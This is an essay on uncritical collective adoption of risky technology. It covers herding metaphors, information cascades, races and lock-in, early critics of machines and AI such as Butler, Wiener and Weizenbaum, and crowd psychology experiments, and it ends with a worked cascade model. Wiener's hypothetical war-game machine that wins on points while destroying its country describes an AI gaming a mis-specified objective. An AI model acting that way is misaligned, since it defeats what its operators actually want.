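# The "herd down the precipice": uncritical collective adoption of risky technology, and its relevance to AI

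## The image of the herd and what it claims

"The herd down the precipice" is a metaphor for a whole population adopting a dangerous technology because everyone else is. Anyone who uses it accuses people of following others when they should be looking for the danger themselves. Critics have made this accusation about artificial intelligence (AI), including the mathematician I. J. Good, who likened humanity to lemmings in 1998.

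"Herd down the precipice" is a descriptive phrase with no known author, not an established technical term. Researchers study parts of the idea under other names, chiefly herding, in which many people do the same thing because they see others do it, and do it more than their own information would lead them to. But people can also adopt a risky technology together for reasons that have little to do with copying, and what would stop them depends on the reason.

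### Swine, lemmings and buffalo

The image goes back at least to the Gospels, where Matthew, Mark and Luke all tell the story of the Gadarene swine. In Matthew's version (8:32), Jesus drives demons out of two men and lets the demons enter a herd of pigs, and the whole herd runs down a steep bank into the sea and drowns. The English adjective *Gadarene*, used to describe a headlong rush, comes from the name of the region. Merriam-Webster dates its first known use in that sense to 1895.

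The demons entered all the pigs, though, so the same outside cause moved every animal at once and the pigs were not copying one another. Likewise, a hundred people who open umbrellas in a shower are responding to the rain, not imitating each other. Anyone who offers a steep adoption curve as proof of herding must first rule out a shared outside cause.

In *The Politics of Experience* (1967), the Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing gave the name "Gadarene swine fallacy" to the mistake of assuming that a group in formation must be on course. He described watching a formation of planes from the ground. One plane may be out of formation and, separately, the whole formation may be off course. Laing was writing about schizophrenia, and he wanted psychiatrists to stop treating oddness as error. He also had weapons in mind, and suggested that a perfectly adjusted bomber pilot may threaten the species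 more than a hospital patient who believes the Bomb is inside him.

Laing also cautioned that a plane that has left the formation is not necessarily on course, and may be further off course than the rest. Likewise, neither the number of people who adopt a technology nor the courage of those who refuse it settles whether it is safe, so someone has to judge the technology itself. Laing left the judgment of the planes' course to an ideal observer on the ground, but nobody living through the arrival of a new technology is in that position.

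The modern version of the image uses lemmings, but the story of their mass suicide is false. In *Lemming Suicide Myth*, an article for the Alaska Department of Fish and Game, Woodford (2003) described how Disney's nature film *White Wilderness* (1958) staged its famous scene of lemmings leaping into the ocean. According to a 1983 investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the film-makers bought lemmings from Inuit children in Manitoba and took them to Alberta, which has no coast. They ran a few dozen of them on a snow-covered turntable to simulate a migration, then threw them off a cliff into a river that stood in for the ocean. The narrator said "This is the last chance to turn back" as the animals reached what he called the final precipice.

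The lemming myth has sources older than Disney. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a geographer in the 1530s thought lemmings fell from the sky in storms, and in crowded years groups of them do set off together in search of food. Some drown, and others, according to Snopes, die because the crowd pushes them over ledges in unfamiliar country. None of this is compulsive, and a BBC crew filmed one lemming that walked up to a cliff edge and stopped. The programme's producer complained, in Reuters' *The Truth about Lemmings* (1998), that scientists had long known the truth and "no one wanted to believe them". The people who repeated the myth are a better example of herding than the lemmings, and the producer compared its growth to a whispering game.

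Goff (2026), in *Cooperation in the Paleolithic*, draws on the US National Park Service to describe the buffalo jump, a hunting method in which people lured a herd towards a cliff while other hunters waited at the bottom. A single buffalo would not jump, but one with a stampede behind it cannot stop. The animals at the front can see the drop, so a warning would not help them, and the hunters benefit from the fall. The usual picture of mindless followers leaves out both of these features.

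### Four claims inside the image

Applied to an actual technology, the phrase packs together four claims, each of which can be true or false on its own:

1. People copy one another.
2. They check less than they could.
3. The harm is large and hard to undo.
4. Warnings existed, and people did not act on them.

The cleanest way to show copying is to compare the choices people make alone with the choices they make after seeing what others did. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) used this comparison to test 13 AI language models against a human benchmark, and it distinguished herding from a stampede. A departure from independent judgment can indicate herding, but a stampede also needs a feedback loop that amplifies small early differences and makes the outcome hard to predict. Unpredictability was close to zero when the models chose independently and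 rose sharply when they influenced one another, as it did among humans. A stampede might therefore have gone the other way if a few early choices had differed. The spread of a real technology can't be rerun to make this comparison, so claims that its adopters copied one another usually rest on weaker evidence.

Uncritical adoption means taking up a technology without checking its risks when it was practical to check them. A hospital that buys a drug without reading the trials is being uncritical, but a patient who trusts her doctor about the same drug is not, because she has no means of testing it. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025) presents an economic model of technology that spreads without proper vetting, with generative AI as one of its examples. AI output looks plausible even when it is false, and a new tool can lower productivity where people vet it badly or misunderstand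 it.

To count as a precipice, the harm must be large, late or sudden, and hard or impossible to undo. Timing matters as much as size. A serious harm that appears among the first few users in the first month gives everyone behind them a reason to stop, but if it takes twenty years to appear, the whole population will already have been exposed.

It is easy to find a warning after something has gone wrong. A fair judgment of whether people should have heeded it depends on whether it was specific, whether it reached people who could act on it, and how it compared with the other warnings in circulation at the time. Some of those will have been false alarms, meaning warnings that led to precaution and later proved unfounded. If these are left out and only the warnings that came true are counted, every crowd will look foolish.

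### Four mechanisms behind the same rush

Seen from outside, a rush is a rush: adoption climbs fast and nearly everyone joins. At least four different mechanisms can produce that curve.

In an **information cascade**, each person sensibly ignores their own private signal (the evidence they had before seeing what others chose) and copies earlier choices, so the group gains no new information. Suppose two empty restaurants are side by side. A couple picks the one on the left, mostly by guessing. The next party has heard slightly better things about the one on the right, but sees people eating on the left, infers that they know something, and joins them. If later parties do the same, the left-hand restaurant fills up, even though the crowd reflects little more than the opinion of the first few diners.

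Nobody in that story was stupid. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of theory, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) stress that a cascade can form among fully rational people, even when the group as a whole has enough information to choose correctly. They also stress that cascades are fragile, because the people in them are nearly indifferent between the options and a little new information can change their choices. A cascade can lead people to reject an option as well as adopt one. The survey cites patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

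A **race** is a competition in which each party sees the danger but takes the risk because losing to a rival seems worse. For example, suppose two newspapers have the same unconfirmed story. Each editor would like another day to check it, but prints it that night because the other might. The blog Do the Math uses fire as a historical example, borrowing the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger's idea that superior technology is "obligate". In its example, a tribe that declined to use fire lost out to tribes that used it to cook, keep warm and attack their competitors.

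**Lock-in** is a state in which an early choice has become too hard to reverse, even if a better one is known. For example, an office may have fifteen years of records in one program's file format and clients who all send documents in that format. Even if everyone there agrees that another program is better, nobody will switch. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish this kind of convergence from cascades because it can happen without anyone learning from others, as long as the benefit of a choice depends on how many other people have made it.

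In a **collective trap**, each person does better by joining, yet all would be better off if nobody had. Suppose some spectators at a football match stand up to see over the row in front. Soon everyone is standing, with tired legs and no better view than before, and anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Many races are also collective traps, but people in a race, unlike the spectators, are trying to beat a rival, as an editor does when chasing a scoop.

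| Mechanism | What participants believe | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | The others probably know something, so this is likely a good choice | Credible new evidence, or learning how little the early adopters knew |
| Race | This is dangerous, but losing to a rival is worse | A limit that binds the rivals too, and that each side can verify |
| Lock-in | Something else may be better, but changing now costs too much | Cheaper switching, or a working alternative that survives the early rush |
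| Collective trap | Joining pays, whatever the others do; it would be better if nobody had started | A rule or agreement that covers everyone at once |

Mistaking one mechanism for another leads to the wrong remedy. A good study of the dangers could quickly end a cascade but have no effect on a race, because the racers already knew about them. A ban could get everyone out of a collective trap, but if the problem is a cascade, it might block a technology that one good trial would have shown to be worth adopting.

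Bikhchandani and colleagues say that most actual cases involve several of these forces together, and the labels are easily confused. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which a mid-sized financial firm starts out cautious about AI, notices that most of the market has adopted it, and buys because by waiting longer "we are falling behind competitors". The paper classifies this as an informational cascade. By the definitions above it looks more like a race, because the firm is afraid of being overtaken and mentions no inference that the others know something about the technology's quality. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the firm would do if it learned that its competitors had adopted on a hunch. In a cascade it would become cautious again, whereas in a race it might well buy anyway. The firm was not wholly uncritical, since it paid extra for the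 vendor with the better record on safety and accuracy. Because the firm and its reasoning were simulated, the case is evidence of little beyond how the terms get confused.

### Staying put can also be fatal

The image implies that the herd was safe before it ran. In *Beware Boldly Going Together*, the economist Robin Hanson tells a parable that at first seems to support this. A band of foragers lives by following one kind of herd through its yearly migration. Someone spots a new kind of animal, which on investigation turns out to be tastier, easier to catch and more numerous. Over a few years, most of the band switches to the new herd. That herd then changes its route into land the elders know little about, and later turns north into harsher country, where it joins others of its kind. Eventually it reaches a steep mountain range a mile high. The animals have feet like goats and climb it in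 a day, but the people would need weeks, and most of them die.

Hanson uses the band to represent humanity, which a few centuries ago left traditional cultures that had proved themselves, at least in their own setting, and changed radically in pursuit of economic growth. He sees a risk that humanity will end up somewhere dangerous and too far from where it started to go back. Hanson (2026) was still making this argument in September, in a post titled *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*.

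The parable only partly fits the four claims. It does have a precipice, since the harm is vast, late and irreversible. But the foragers did check, and for years the new herd was better by every test they could run. Nobody ignored a specific warning, because there was none. A population can go over the edge without being careless, and telling such a population to think harder would not save it.

The first reply to the parable came from colin362053, a reader of Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, who offered an equally good story with the opposite lesson. In it, the band listens to its elders, ignores the tastier animals and follows a dwindling herd until both die out. The reader pointed out that conditions change whether or not people do, so there may be nothing safe to return to. The tribe without fire illustrates the same point. Both stories are invented, so neither is evidence for or against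 adopting a technology, but the reply does remove the presumption that refusing one is the cautious choice. Refusal also carries risk, and the same four questions apply to it.

Other readers proposed spreading the risk by having some groups try the new path while others keep to the old one. This happens in Hanson's story, where a few foragers stayed with the original herd and presumably lived. One commenter doubted that it would work in the modern world, because where everyone is densely connected, the small groups that might have stayed behind tend to be absorbed before anyone needs them. Another commenter applied the parable to "the AI herd" and saw a difference. Hanson's foragers could not see the mountains, but with AI, the commenter wrote, many of the dangers are already in view, and the individual forager does not seem to have much choice about whether to follow. If that is right, people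 facing AI are more like the buffalo at the front of the stampede than like Hanson's foragers.

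## Warnings about machines, 1863 to 1986

Long before AI, people argued about whether anyone has much choice about following the herd. Between 1863 and 1986, the novelist Samuel Butler, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, the technology-policy scholar David Collingridge and the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that societies take up machines without ever deciding to. None of them offered much evidence that people copy one another, and most of what they described is lock-in, which can happen without copying.

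### Butler: one convenience at a time

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in his twenties, had signed "Cellarius". Butler applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He argued that machines improve far faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to people does for them what natural selection does for living things. They cannot reproduce by themselves, but people build, feed and mend them. Butler expected humans to become the machines' domestic animals and, on the whole, to be treated well.

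No single step on this path looks like a surrender. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them," Butler wrote, as more people spend their lives tending or improving machines. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that anyone who called this impossible proved that the servitude had already begun. That is a weak test, because dependence on a thing is not in itself a harm. By the same test, people would be slaves to food and shelter, which they cannot give up either.

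Butler made a better argument in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has abolished its machines. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do it. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise's writer is afraid not of existing machines but of "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He wants to check them while people still can, even if that means destroying advanced machines that do no harm. In a later chapter, *The Machines*, he explains why waiting makes this harder. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so suddenly removing it would be like doubling the number of mouths with no extra means of feeding them. He also estimates that people with no machines at all would be extinct in six weeks, so he asks only for the destruction of the machines they can spare.

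This is lock-in, and the treatise gives it a cause: the engines feed more people, and the extra people then need the engines.

The treatise says that human bondage "will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Butler put this line, which sounds like a warning about blindness, into the case made by people who have considered the prospect and are content with it. They think that the change will be too gradual to hurt anyone's pride, that the machines will need people and so treat them kindly, and that most of mankind will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. The treatise rejects their view with horror and very little argument.

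Another Erewhonian replies that machines are only extra limbs. A man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm, and on this view he depends on the spade as he depends on his leg. The Erewhonians side with the first writer and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they settle on after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used. The decision leads to civil wars that nearly ruin the country.

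It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. In his preface he recalled a second article in The Press that treated machines from a different point of view, which he also used in the novel. Of the four claims in the herd image, he argued seriously only that the change would be hard to undo, and merely asserted the harm. Some of his characters have thought about the matter quite carefully.

### Wiener: machines that outpace their critics

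Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He discussed its social dangers in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and set out the argument most compactly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He began the 1960 paper by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and must therefore stay under their control. As evidence, he cited checkers programs that learned from the record of earlier games and could beat the people who had written them after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

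Wiener also argued that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but if it acts much faster than they can follow, they may understand it only after it has finished, when their criticism is correct but useless. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. An off switch does not solve the problem, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Similarly, he pointed out, patients with locomotor ataxia can have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because they cannot sense the position of their bodies.

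Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His most serious example was a machine that learns when to fire the weapons in a push-button war. Enough real wars to train it would probably destroy humanity, so its programmers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country.

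Another of his examples fits the argument less well. The owner of a bottle factory sets it to maximum output and goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped six months earlier. But anyone can count the bottles piling up in a warehouse, so the machine was not too fast for him to follow. He failed to make an easy check, which is a plain case of uncritical adoption.

Wiener also applied the argument to science as a whole, but with the roles reversed, since people move faster than the process they are part of. Fifty years of science are like a day in one person's life, so each scientist sees only a small part of where the work is going. He argued that even those who think some knowledge is always better than none cannot assume that it is best to use new powers as fast as possible.

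In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener placed the relations between people and machines among the "moral traps" his generation was likely to fall into. He wrote that "gadget worshippers" like to hand dangerous decisions to machines partly because they can then escape the blame, which gives them a motive not to check. This motive is plausible, but Wiener based it on his impression of the public and his colleagues, without a survey or experiment. His explanation of why some harms would arrive too suddenly to correct is much stronger.

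### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum came to the subject through a program he wrote. He had fled Nazi Germany with his family in 1936, worked on early banking software for General Electric, and then moved to MIT, where in 1966 he released ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, it imitated a psychotherapist by following rules and a script. It often turned remarks into questions, so a user who typed that they were unhappy would be asked why. Weizenbaum considered it a gimmick that might dazzle people but would not fool them.

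Weizenbaum's secretary, who had seen him create the program, tried it and soon asked him to leave the room. For the rest of his life he told this story as a sign of the attachments people would form to computers. It is weak evidence, because someone typing about her private life might well want her employer out of the room whatever she believed about the software. His colleagues' reaction is stronger evidence, because they were in a position to know better. Some predicted that chatbots would soon provide cheap therapy for everyone, and the astronomer Carl Sagan took up the idea too. Even now, technical knowledge does not seem to stop people from responding emotionally to such programs. In September 2023, a few days after ChatGPT gained a voice, OpenAI's head of safety posted that she had felt "heard & warm" in a conversation with it. She had never tried therapy but supposed this was probably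 what it was like.

ELIZA's users were not a herd, however. As far as the stories go, each reacted to the program individually, like people who all open their umbrellas when it rains. Their reactions were similar because they shared a susceptibility, not because they copied one another.

These reactions moved Weizenbaum to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), as ben-Aaron noted in the introduction to an interview with him, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985). Much of the book is about the difference between human judgment and calculation. It also contains the most careful argument by any of these writers about how a society becomes unable to do without a machine.

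### How a tool nobody needed becomes indispensable

Weizenbaum had a particular opponent in mind. Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, had already made fun of the typical essay on computers, which lists their benefits and often goes on to argue that without them the social order would have collapsed by now. His reply is in a passage that Carr (2008), in *Eliza's World*, reprinted after his death. Spelled out, it has five steps:

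1. An organisation brings a computer into some complex activity.
2. It then rearranges other parts of its work around the computer.
3. After enough rearranging, nobody can take the computer out without wrecking the whole. Weizenbaum said that to call it "indispensable" at this point is virtually a tautology.
4. Bringing it in may therefore have been "an irreversible commitment", whether or not anyone thought of it as one.
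5. So the fact that society cannot do without computers today is no evidence that it needed them in the first place.

Suppose a bank buys a computer to check its ledger clerks' sums. In the first year a breakdown is a nuisance, and the clerks carry on without it. Then the bank stops replacing clerks who retire, opens more accounts than any staff could manage by hand, and promises every customer an up-to-date balance each morning. Ten years later a breakdown would close the bank. The manager would be right to say that the bank could not run without the computer, but that would not show whether the bank had to buy it in the first place.

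Weizenbaum thought this had happened to the United States as a whole. He wrote that postwar society could have survived without the computer, but that the most "progressive" parts of government, business and industry gave it an "enthusiastic, uncritical embrace" that soon made it essential to the society it had helped to shape. Economists worked out a formal theory of lock-in some years later.

Weizenbaum also held that computers had arrived just in time to "entrench and stabilize" institutions that might otherwise have been rebuilt or left to totter. This seems to contradict the rest of his argument, because if the institutions were about to give way, somebody did need the computer. He would have to answer that society could have survived with different institutions. He plainly thought some of those would have been better, and he may be right, but there is no way to test it.

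The steps from convenience to dependence are convincing, but the passage gives much less support for the word "uncritical". It does not describe how any government department or company decided to buy a computer, and many buyers presumably costed such expensive machines with some care. His ironic quotation marks around "enthusiastic" and "progressive" hint at a fashion, which would involve copying, but he did not trace who copied whom.

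In the discussion published with Carr's essay, Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired magazine, tested the passage by replacing the word "computer" with "printing" and leaving nearly everything else alone. The result reads just as well. Printing, too, was not necessary for survival until societies had adopted it and reorganised themselves around it, and Kelly believed that they were better off as a result. He concluded that being pervasive and irreversible is not enough to make a technology worrying. He was right, and Weizenbaum's five steps include no reason to think the commitment a bad one. Irreversibility makes a mistake harder to correct, but it does not show that one was made. However, Kelly also called these features "reasons to celebrate", based on the history of printing and writing, and this does not follow. The passage would read equally well with "asbestos" in it, since builders put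 asbestos into so many walls and pipes that removing it became a large industry.

### McCarthy, Kuipers and Lederberg reply

AI researchers answered the book within weeks, some of them angrily. John McCarthy, of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, had a draft review ready in March 1976. McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made it hard to tell what he thought. In the version that Physics Today (1977) printed in January, McCarthy accused Weizenbaum of arguing by "moralistic invective". A reader, Daniel Greenberger of City College in New York, objected in a letter printed as Physics Today's *Book-review complaint* (1977) that asking McCarthy to review a book that attacked his own work was "letting the wolf tend the sheep".

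McCarthy found five main points in the book: that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, that there are tasks they should not do, that science has given people a wrong view of life, that science is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, accepted only the point about tasks as a fair description. His main point, he wrote, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough to understand it. Neither man listed the argument about indispensability. Both were unusually well placed to debate how society had taken up the computer, but their exchange was about psychotherapy, the Defense Department and the authority of science.

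Weizenbaum and McCarthy came closest to the question of adoption when they disagreed about therapy by machine. Weizenbaum opposed it even if it appeared to work. He wrote that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, and he feared that patients who confided in a machine would learn to see themselves as objects. *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (McCarthy, 1976) proposed debating whether it could be immoral even to try to write such a program, assuming it would undergo medicine's customary tests for effectiveness and side effects. McCarthy was hardly an uncritical adopter, since he thought work on such a program was premature and knew of no candidate he would support. He worried instead about restrictions on research. He thought that the technology assessment movement, which wanted new technologies' effects on society examined, was wrongly seeking a power of approval over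 research, and that Weizenbaum was helping it by calling some research "obscene".

Much here depends on whether a test could detect the harm. McCarthy's medical trial would detect a program that made its patients worse, but it would probably miss the harm Weizenbaum had in mind, a slow change in what a whole culture believes a human being to be. However, Weizenbaum did not describe anything that could have shown that he was wrong.

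Benjamin Kuipers, at MIT's AI laboratory, thought the "harsh and sometimes shrill" accusations in Weizenbaum's book hid some good points. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book, "Computer Power and Human Reason"*, Kuipers (1976) tried to put those points more calmly. He agreed that a computer should not serve as a psychiatrist or a judge, but his reason was technical. Both jobs require the professional and the client to share a good deal of culture, which even an intelligent computer would lack. He also wanted the public to understand that a human is responsible for any act of a machine, particularly since computers can behave in more unexpected ways than other machines. That rule gives somebody a reason to check a machine before switching it on, but it does not slow down one that is already running. Kuipers, McCarthy and Weizenbaum (1976) published their exchange in the SIGART Newsletter,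 a periodical for AI researchers.

The most searching reply had few readers at the time. It was a review by Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist who had helped start DENDRAL, an early AI project in chemistry. According to his note on the typescript, the New York Times Book Review had solicited and accepted the review but, as far as he knew, never printed it. Lederberg (1976) sent the text to McCarthy in a message headed *Weizenbaum book*. He granted that computer scientists in the early 1950s had made extravagant predictions, such as high-quality machine translation from Russian, and that everyone should now be more critical, but he added that many well-informed people in the field already were.

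But Lederberg did not share Weizenbaum's confidence about "deciding which innovations are dangerous". Weizenbaum had warned that machines able to interpret speech would be used for snooping. Lederberg agreed that such machines might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but said they might also free millions of office workers from typing out other people's words. Both predictions were reasonable in 1976, and nobody had a way to weigh one against the other. Lederberg advised treating any complex program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience", however clever its designers were.

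That is sensible, but gaining experience takes time, and Weizenbaum's five steps happen in the meantime. The bank loses its clerks while it is still finding out whether its computer is a good idea.

### Collingridge: too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, of Aston University in Birmingham, described what is now known as the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, the rest of the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

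One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. This was understandable, because dust was the harm its members could see. Even if they had guessed at traffic jams, exhaust fumes and suburbs that nobody can live in without a car, they would have had no evidence to offer. The suburbs had already been built by the time the evidence arrived.

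If Collingridge is right, early adopters often had no practical way to check a technology's risks, so they were not being uncritical. An early warning that later comes true may have been little more than luck. Collingridge therefore put little faith in better forecasting and recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct. A city unsure where its people will want to travel might prefer buses to trams, even if trams look slightly better on current figures, because it can move a bus route in a week.

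His argument about irreversibility was more systematic than Weizenbaum's, but the dilemma has exceptions. Some harms show up in small, early tests, which is why regulators can require drug trials before sale. The dilemma is strongest for harms that appear late.

### Winner: sleepwalking and staying awake

Winner held people more responsible. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) and *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), he developed the idea of "technological somnambulism", in which modern societies sleepwalk through changes that remake the conditions of their lives. He preferred this to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and leaves society no choice, because people who are sleepwalking can still wake up and choose.

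He blamed the habit partly on an old idea that a tool is something people pick up, use and put down again. Engineers think about how to make it, users think about the job at hand, and no one is responsible for asking what life will be like once everyone has one. A person can know how a car engine works, and drive well, without having thought about what cars do to a town.

Winner's best-known cases involve more awareness than his theory suggests. In one, University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that was too expensive for small farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the handling. Winner stressed that nobody had plotted this. But the growers who went out of business almost certainly noticed the machine, and those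 who bought it may have feared being undercut, which is closer to a race by the definitions used here. The case is good evidence that nobody chose the overall result, but much weaker evidence that nobody was paying attention.

Some builders of large technologies also recognized the risks and discussed them publicly. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an abundant source of energy, but it would require more vigilance and more stable institutions than society was used to.

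The Amish are the standard example of people who deliberate before they adopt. In Old Order communities, the members of a church district consider how a new device would affect their life together, and they often compromise between accepting and refusing it. Many districts keep the telephone out of the house but allow a shared one in a shed nearby. Their practice shows that adoption without a decision is not inevitable. However, Amish communities are small and share a religious discipline, advantages that a country lacks. They can also partly avoid Collingridge's dilemma by watching their neighbours use a device for years before they rule on it, though this depends on other people adopting it first.

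## How sensible people come to follow a mistaken crowd, 1895 to 2010

Watching the neighbours before adopting a new device, as the Amish do, is usually a sensible way to save trouble. But it can also lead a whole population into the same mistake, even if everyone reasons well. Economists didn't work out how this happens until 1992. For most of the century before that, writers on crowds assumed that anyone who followed a crowd had stopped thinking.

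### The mindless crowd

The best-known statement of this view came from Gustave Le Bon, a popular writer who had trained as a doctor. In *The Crowd* (1895), he held that people acquire new psychological characteristics "from the mere fact of their being assembled". He thought that people in a crowd feel anonymous and powerful, respond to images and slogans instead of arguments, and catch emotions from one another like a disease. He compared a person in a crowd to a grain of sand among others, "which the wind stirs up at will". Le Bon did not separate imitation among the members of a crowd from obedience to a leader, though they are different problems. His comparison fits only obedience, since grains of sand do not copy each other and the wind in his account was often a leader with prestige.

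The British surgeon Wilfred Trotter proposed a biological cause in *Instincts of the Herd in Peace and War* (1916). He argued that humans are gregarious animals with a herd instinct that makes the group's opinions feel self-evident. Someone influenced by this instinct can be calm and alone at home, convinced that they reasoned their way to what everyone else believes. This fits the adoption of technology better than Le Bon's account does, because people mostly buy machines in shops and offices, not in mobs. However, the explanation is nearly circular, because Trotter's evidence for the instinct was the same herd-following that the instinct was supposed to explain. It also doesn't explain why people take up one novelty and ignore the next.

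Le Bon's evidence was weak too. He relied heavily on episodes from the French Revolution that suited his argument. The historian George Rudé studied police records of the revolutionary crowds for a 1959 book and found mostly shopkeepers, craftsmen and wage-earners with definite aims, often to do with the price of bread. Le Bon's idea is still used despite the weak evidence. An essay on the blog of the Millennium Alliance for Humanity and the Biosphere (MAHB) calls *The Crowd* a seminal work and applies it to television, the internet and society's failure to act on climate change.

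### Asch's lines and the smoke-filled room

The psychologist Solomon Asch tested how far people would follow a group that was plainly wrong. In the experiment he published in 1951, a student joined a group of about eight for what looked like a test of eyesight. In each of 18 rounds, each person said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the rounds they gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. The task was easy. Of 37 people who did it without a group to mislead them, 35 made no mistakes.

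Of the 50 students who faced the false majority, 37 went along with it at least once, and about a third of the students' answers over the 12 rounds were wrong. About two answers in three were therefore correct despite a unanimous group, and a quarter of the students never gave way, although textbooks usually stress how many conformed. In other versions of the experiment, a single ally who answered correctly prevented most of the errors.

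Asch also interviewed the students afterwards. Most of those who had often yielded said they thought their own eyes must be wrong, since everyone else agreed. Others knew that the group was wrong but did not want to stand out. Answering in private would have been enough to stop these embarrassed students from copying, whereas those who doubted their eyes would have stopped if they had learned that the others were actors. When Asch let students write their answers down, errors fell sharply, which suggests that embarrassment mattered more than the interviews implied.

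Sociologists who studied disasters found less mindless behavior than they had expected. Enrico Quarantelli, who worked on a series of disaster studies at the University of Chicago in the early 1950s, concluded that panicked flight is rare and happens mainly when people think their last way out is closing. In 1979 eleven people died in a crush outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati, and newspapers called it a stampede. The sociologist Norris Johnson (1987) went through the witnesses' statements and found that people had mostly tried to help one another. Many of those further back could not tell that people ahead of them were falling, just as buffalo at the back of a herd cannot see the drop.

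Other people's calm can be just as dangerous. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it. When two other people in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke, only one student in ten reported it. Latané and Darley thought that each student had looked to the others for information and taken their calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

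### Ann, Bob and Carol

That mistake is easy to make, because other people's behaviour is usually good evidence. Two economic models published in 1992 showed how far it can lead careful people astray. One was by Abhijit Banerjee, and the other was in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). The second paper's epigraph comes from Matthew's Gospel, where the blind lead the blind and "both shall fall into the ditch", although the people in its model reason carefully.

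Banerjee's example was a starker version of the two-restaurant story. Guidebooks slightly favour one restaurant, but 99 of 100 diners have private information that the other is better. The one diner whose information agrees with the guidebooks happens to choose first. His choice cancels the second diner's information, so she follows the guidebooks, and all 100 end up at the worse restaurant.

The model by Bikhchandani and his co-authors can be used to calculate how often this goes wrong. Suppose people decide one after another whether to adopt a new device. The device is equally likely to be good or bad, and an adopter gains as much from a good one as they lose from a bad one. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, which is more than one half. They can see earlier people's choices but not their signals. Anyone who finds adopting and not adopting equally attractive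 tosses a coin. In a later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues named the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol.

1. Ann has nothing to go on but her signal, so she follows it, and everyone after her can work out what it was.
2. If Bob's signal agrees with Ann's choice, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose Ann and Bob both adopted, but Carol's signal is unfavourable. Hers cancels Ann's, which leaves Bob's choice to decide the matter. Bob probably had a favourable signal, though he may have had an unfavourable one and tossed a coin. His choice is weak evidence, but it still points towards adopting. If p is 0.7, Carol should put the chance that the device is good at about 57%, so she adopts.
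4. Carol would also have adopted with a favourable signal, so her choice tells the fourth person nothing. He is in the same position as Carol was, and so is everyone after him.

A million people may then adopt the device because of two early choices, one of which could have been decided by a coin toss. If Ann and Bob had both rejected it, the same reasoning would have led everyone else to reject it too. If one had adopted it and the other had rejected it, their choices would have cancelled out, and Carol would have been in the same position as Ann.

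To find the chance of a wrong cascade, suppose the device is in fact bad. Ann adopts only if her signal is wrong, which has probability 1 − p. Bob then adopts if his signal is wrong too, or if it is right and the coin lands the wrong way, which together have probability (1 − p) + p/2. Multiplying the two gives (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 19.5% when p is 0.7. The chance that both correctly reject the device is p(1 + p)/2, or 59.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two people start again with the same odds. So the chance that the cascade, when it comes, is a wrong one is 19.5 divided by the sum of 19.5 and 59.5, which is about 25%. In general it is

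(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

A person deciding alone with the same signal would be wrong 30% of the time. The crowd does barely better, although its members' combined signals would be enough to make them almost certain of the right answer. If eleven people wrote down their signals and took a vote, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. With 101 people, it would be wrong less than once in 10,000.

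| Accuracy of each signal (p) | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A vote among eleven signals is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
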